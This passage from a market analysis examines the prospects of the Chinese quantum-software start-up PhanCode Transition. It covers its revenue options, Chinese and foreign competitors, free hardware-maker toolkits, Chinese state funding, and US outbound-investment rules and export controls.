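The case against a specialist is also strong. Google's simulator, Liu's library and Qubrio are all publicly available, so a customer with a general model can start from the same tools. Agents can also write checkers, as they did at Phasecraft. The advantage of Residual Agents over a general model was short-lived, since Opus 5.5 already scores about eight points higher. Du and colleagues' system may still be worth using where cost matters more than the score.

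Data from real machines would be harder to copy. A decoder can learn the faults of a particular chip, and a compiler can use that chip's measured error rates to choose between a longer route and a noisier gate. But hardware makers control these data, and Google and IonQ already develop their own decoders. PhanCode Transition would need a partner willing to share the data.

Qubrio shows what such a partnership would have to provide. To adapt Qubrio to a new neutral-atom machine, developers change the description given to the model, the checker's rules and the simulator's figures, but keep most of the algorithm. The machine's maker already has all the information needed, so it would hire a start-up only if that were cheaper or better than having its own engineers make the changes with a general model.

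## Competitors, customers and government policy

PhanCode Transition might sell to three groups. Hardware makers could license a compiler and supply it with their machines. Developers could pay for tools on a cloud service, by subscription or per run. Industrial companies could pay for a project on one of their problems, usually for a fixed fee.

### What quantum software earns

Licences are the most profitable because another copy costs almost nothing, but China has few quantum computer makers to buy them. Projects are easier to sell today because a customer may pay just to find out whether quantum computing suits it. But every project needs specialists' time, so costs rise with revenue.

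The hypothetical company with 20 employees and a payroll of 12 million yuan a year could cover its salaries by selling four licences at 3 million yuan each, or six projects at 2 million each. Covering them with cloud subscriptions would be much harder. If 2% of the roughly 5,000 users of Jin Yirong's cloud service in Beijing each paid 1,000 yuan a month, they would bring in 1.2 million yuan a year, a tenth of the payroll.

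Few companies that sell only quantum software publish their revenue. Zapata, a Harvard spinout, reported revenue of $5.7 million for 2023, six years after its founding, and a much larger loss. It had already turned towards generative AI by then. It shut down in October 2024 and later restarted.

The best Chinese figures come from Jin's own company, 相干科技 (roughly "Coherence Technology"), which sells control electronics. Huxiu reports that its revenue, all from control systems, rose from just over 3 million yuan in 2024 to 31 million (about $4.3 million) in 2025. Each superconducting qubit needs its own control lines, so doubling the number of qubits roughly doubles the equipment needed. At around 100 qubits, control makes up more than 60% of the machine's cost. A compiler doesn't bring in more revenue as machines grow unless the seller ties the fee to their size. The tenfold growth is therefore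 good evidence of demand for quantum equipment in China but weak evidence of demand for software.

Abroad, too, companies that build machines earn most of the revenue. IonQ, Quantinuum, D-Wave and Rigetti together reported $188.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Heffernan's *Quantum Computing's Quarter* (2026). At that rate, they earn as much in about two days as 相干科技 did in all of 2025. Quantinuum (2026) says its revenue for the quarter rose 233% from a year earlier. These companies also sell software, but the totals don't show how much software would earn on its own.

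证券时报's *政策与资本加持 量子计算“AlphaGo时刻”越来越近*, an interview with the physicist Ding Hong, cites a government research institute's prediction that the Chinese quantum computing industry will exceed 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2026. That is nearly four times what the four foreign companies would earn in a year at their third-quarter rate. The forecast either counts much more than sales to customers or is too high, so it is a poor guide to what a software start-up can earn.

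Jin expects the first paying customers to come from quantum chemistry and drug design, followed by finance and then quantum AI. He says chemical calculations already take about 30% of the world's supercomputer time, so these users have budgets that could be spent on quantum computing instead. PhanCode Transition is reportedly starting with combinatorial optimisation and quantum machine learning. These correspond to finance and quantum AI, where the evidence for a quantum advantage is weaker than in chemistry and drug design.

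### The closest Chinese rivals

News of two funding rounds for 中科量枢 (Zhongke Liangshu), a company with a very similar plan, came out on 20 July 2026, six days after PhanCode Transition's announcement. Zhongke Liangshu also wants to combine quantum computing with AI and to sell a full stack of software, from an operating system to industry applications.

| Company | Main product | Origin | Funding |
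|---|---|---|---|
| PhanCode Transition | Software stack for four kinds of hardware, applications, AI agents | University researchers and former Baidu staff | Seed round, tens of millions of yuan, July 2026 |
| 中科量枢 | Operating system, compiler platform, algorithms and applications | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Computing Technology | Angel and angel+ rounds, tens of millions of yuan each, July 2026 |
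| Arclight Quantum | isQ, a quantum programming language with its own tools | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Software | Angel round, tens of millions of yuan, 2021; Series A, December 2025 |
| Liangkun Technology (FieldQuantum) | AI for science | Team from Tsinghua, Peking University and other institutions | Angel and angel+ rounds, several hundred million yuan in total |

An angel round is roughly the same stage as a seed round, and an "angel+" round extends it. Series A is the next stage, when investors usually expect a working product.

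中科量枢 looks like the most direct threat. It was founded only in March 2026 but has already named partners, while PhanCode Transition has named none. 韩忠楠 (2026) reports in *“十五五”量子产业布局提速* that 中科量枢 works on simulators and compilers with China Telecom, Huawei and the quantum equipment maker QuantumCTek (国盾), and is developing an operating system with makers of neutral-atom and superconducting machines. It also has a research agreement with PetroChina's exploration institute covering reservoir simulation, route planning and the simulation of large molecules. 韩 gives no contract values, and "cooperation" in a funding announcement can mean very little.

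中科量枢 probably has more money too, since it has raised two rounds to PhanCode Transition's one. Its chief scientist, Sun Xiaoming, heads the quantum computing committee of the China Computer Federation, the main professional body for computer scientists, which should help with recruitment and introductions. PhanCode Transition's founders can point to widely used software and to published compilers for trapped-ion quantum computers. 中科量枢 doesn't mention any trapped-ion partners.

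Arclight needed more than four years to get from its angel round to its Series A, which shows how long this business can take. The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Quantum Software Startup Announces Angel Round* (2021) reports that the company would spend its first tens of millions of yuan on products, building a team and combining quantum algorithms with other new technologies. Five years later, PhanCode Transition listed much the same uses for its seed funding.

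Liangkun overlaps less with PhanCode Transition and would compete with it mainly for customers in materials and medicine. Liangkun is aimed at scientific research, and its team includes specialists in materials chemistry and high-performance computing, according to EqualOcean's *FieldQuantum has completed hundreds of millions of CNY in angel round financing*. Lighthouse, which incubated PhanCode Transition, also advises Liangkun.

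Another PhanCode Transition investor, Xiaomiao Langcheng, has also backed Fuxi Quantum. This is normal for a venture fund, which expects most of its companies to fail and a few to make up for the losses. It means the fund can profit from quantum software even if PhanCode Transition does not succeed.

### Foreign software and Chinese hardware

PhanCode Transition's seed round is unremarkable by foreign standards. Haiqu, which is building an operating system for today's noisy quantum computers, raised $11 million at the same stage, according to MaC Venture Capital's *Haiqu Raises $11 Million in Seed Round*. That amount is within the possible range for PhanCode Transition's round.

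Phasecraft is further along. The University of Bristol reports that it raised $34 million in its Series B, a later funding round, and has received more than $50 million in total, including grants. Its hardware partners include Google, IBM, Quantinuum and QuEra. Its industrial customers and partners include the chemicals company Johnson Matthey, the solar-cell developer Oxford PV, the telecoms company BT and the operator of Britain's energy system. Phasecraft doesn't build quantum computers, and its partnerships show that an independent software company can get access to several of the best. As far as is known, most of its money has come from investors and grants rather than sales.

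The Finnish company Quanscient (2026), which raised €10 million in May 2026, has taken a less risky approach. It sells cloud software that simulates physical effects such as heat and magnetism on ordinary computers, and it also develops quantum algorithms. Customers can use the software now, however quantum hardware develops. PhanCode Transition could do something similar with classical optimisation, where Liu Jinguo has expertise, but it hasn't announced such a product.

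Chinese hardware makers raise far more than PhanCode. Taiyi raised 1 billion yuan, and Origin Quantum, which makes superconducting machines in Hefei, raised nearly as much in 2022. They need the money for laboratories, chips and refrigerators, but a software team costing 12 million yuan a year would use only 1.2% of Taiyi's 1 billion yuan each year.

### Competing with free software

Hardware makers already give away much of their software. Developers can download IBM's Qiskit, Google's Cirq, Quantinuum's Pytket and Origin's QPanda for free. Nvidia, whose processors simulate and help control quantum computers, also offers its CUDA-Q platform for free.

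They do this because software helps sell machines. Suppose a maker earns 10 million yuan in profit on each quantum computer and spends 12 million a year on its compiler. If two more customers a year buy a machine because of the free compiler, the maker gains 8 million yuan a year. A software company with the same costs and no machines to sell has to charge for the compiler.

Jin wants 相干科技 to follow this model. After control systems, he plans to sell a complete quantum computer with the company's own chip in 2026, and then to build a platform for developers. He compares this goal to what Nvidia did with CUDA, the software that made its processors the standard choice for AI. A potential customer for PhanCode Transition's compiler could therefore become a competitor. Jin also points out that Nvidia leaves the AI models to others, so such a platform might still need outside companies to write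 the applications.

PhanCode Transition's investors reply that users will want one layer of software that works across different machines. Ding says nobody yet knows which of the competing hardware designs will win, so customers who write all their software for one maker's machine may have to rewrite it. An independent company can also recommend any maker's machine, while a hardware maker has good reason not to recommend a rival's.

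Users can get a common layer without PhanCode Transition. Amazon's Braket service already offers machines from several makers through one account, and the free toolkits have extensions for other companies' hardware. Users probably won't pay for convenience alone. A paid layer would have to produce noticeably better programs than the free ones, or come with testing, maintenance and support that a bank or an oil company can rely on. Other companies have made money selling such services for free software.

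The argument also depends on the hardware staying varied. If one design wins, its maker's own software will be enough for most customers. If several designs survive for different purposes, the common layer becomes more valuable but takes more work to keep up to date. PhanCode Transition's plan best suits a period of perhaps five to ten years in which several kinds of machine are useful and none dominates.

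### Chinese plans and public money

Government policy makes such a period easier to survive. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, puts quantum technology first among six "future industries", ahead of others such as nuclear fusion and brain–computer interfaces. 证券时报 reports that the plan calls for a general-purpose, fault-tolerant quantum computer and for scalable special-purpose machines. These are hardware goals, but the machines will also need software.

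In 2025 the industry ministry invited companies and institutes to compete for 17 tasks in quantum computing, communication and measurement (工业和信息化部, *关于组织开展 2025 年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2025). The ministry wanted applications in medicine, transport, energy and finance, two of which are also on PhanCode Transition's list. Under this system, the government publishes a problem and selects teams to solve it. Selection gives a young company credibility with state-owned customers but doesn't guarantee sales.

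Public investment funds are the other main channel for government support. In 2025 the central government announced a venture fund for technologies including quantum computing. The fund is supposed to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan, much of it from local governments and private investors. Shanghai, where PhanCode Transition is based, set up a 10 billion yuan fund for future industries in 2024. PhanCode Transition's announcement names three venture investors and no government fund, so this money may still be available in a later round. Local funds often expect a company to hire or open offices in their area in return.

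So much public money also keeps competitors alive. Ding accepts that quantum investment is in a bubble and considers this normal for a new technology, because good teams get enough money to speed up their work and the market later removes the weak ones. He benefits from the enthusiasm, since he leads a quantum hardware project. He expects quantum computers to solve small but real scientific problems in three to five years, and large, practical machines to take 10 or 20 years. A company funded during the boom could easily run out of money in between.

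### US investment rules

American policy limits both who can invest in Chinese quantum companies and what technology those companies can buy. The investment rules, described in the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), took effect on 2 January 2025. They require American investors to report some deals with Chinese technology companies and forbid others. Nearly all quantum computing deals covered by the rules are forbidden, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026).

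According to Pillsbury's *prohibited and notifiable transactions*, the ban in computing applies only to a company that develops a quantum computer or produces critical components for one, such as the refrigerators that cool superconducting chips. US Treasury's *Quantum computer* (2024) gives the legal definition of a quantum computer as one that computes using quantum effects such as superposition and entanglement. A company that only writes programs for such machines seems to fall outside this wording. This would be less clear if the company helped a partner design a machine, which is how Schmid and colleagues think the best compilers will be developed.

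Current AI rules depend on a system's purpose and how much computing power its developer used to train it. A start-up that builds agents on other companies' models would probably stay below the limits.

This could soon change, because on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a ban on American investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, however small. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on an AI model and specifically includes agent software. PhanCode Transition's agent platform would bring it under the ban even if its quantum software did not.

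The US Treasury's proposed rule would apply to investments above $50,000 but exempt many financial ones, such as stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). A company could not easily avoid the ban by moving abroad, because it would also cover foreign companies that Chinese owners or managers control.

In early December 2026 the old rules still apply. The Treasury is taking comments on its proposed outbound investment rule until 7 December and must issue a final version by 13 March 2027. The law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the rule would not be retroactive. An American fund that invested now might therefore keep its shares but be unable to join the next round. The three investors in PhanCode Transition's seed round are Chinese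 firms, so in practice the rule would narrow the company's choice of later investors.

### US export controls

Export rules affect hardware makers more, but some also cover software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on several quantum items, including certain machines and components and the software and technical knowledge used to develop them. A Chinese company can't count on buying an advanced American quantum computer to test its compiler, or on getting confidential details of how one works. But it can still build on tools such as Qiskit and Pytket, because US export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can download.

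In November 2026 the same agency introduced a rule on AI chips that restricts foreign data centres from supplying large amounts of computing power over the internet to companies with headquarters in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Its main aim is to stop those companies from training advanced AI models. PhanCode Transition is unlikely to rent enough chips at the seed stage for the rule to matter, but it could matter later if the company wanted to train large models of its own.

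The Entity List, by contrast, names individual organisations that the US Bureau of Industry and Security believes have acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to send these organisations products and technology covered by US export rules. In May 2024 the bureau added 22 Chinese organisations because of their work on quantum technology. Huawei and QuantumCTek, two of 中科量枢's partners, were already on the list. Working with a listed company doesn't put a partner on the list, but it can make American suppliers more cautious. No known official statement names PhanCode Transition.

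The restrictions also benefit Chinese software companies commercially. A state-owned oil company or telecoms operator has good reason to avoid a paid American compiler if the US government could cut off updates and support. PhanCode Transition describes its software as "domestic" to appeal to such buyers. 中科量枢 can also offer domestic software, and it has already started working with some of these buyers.
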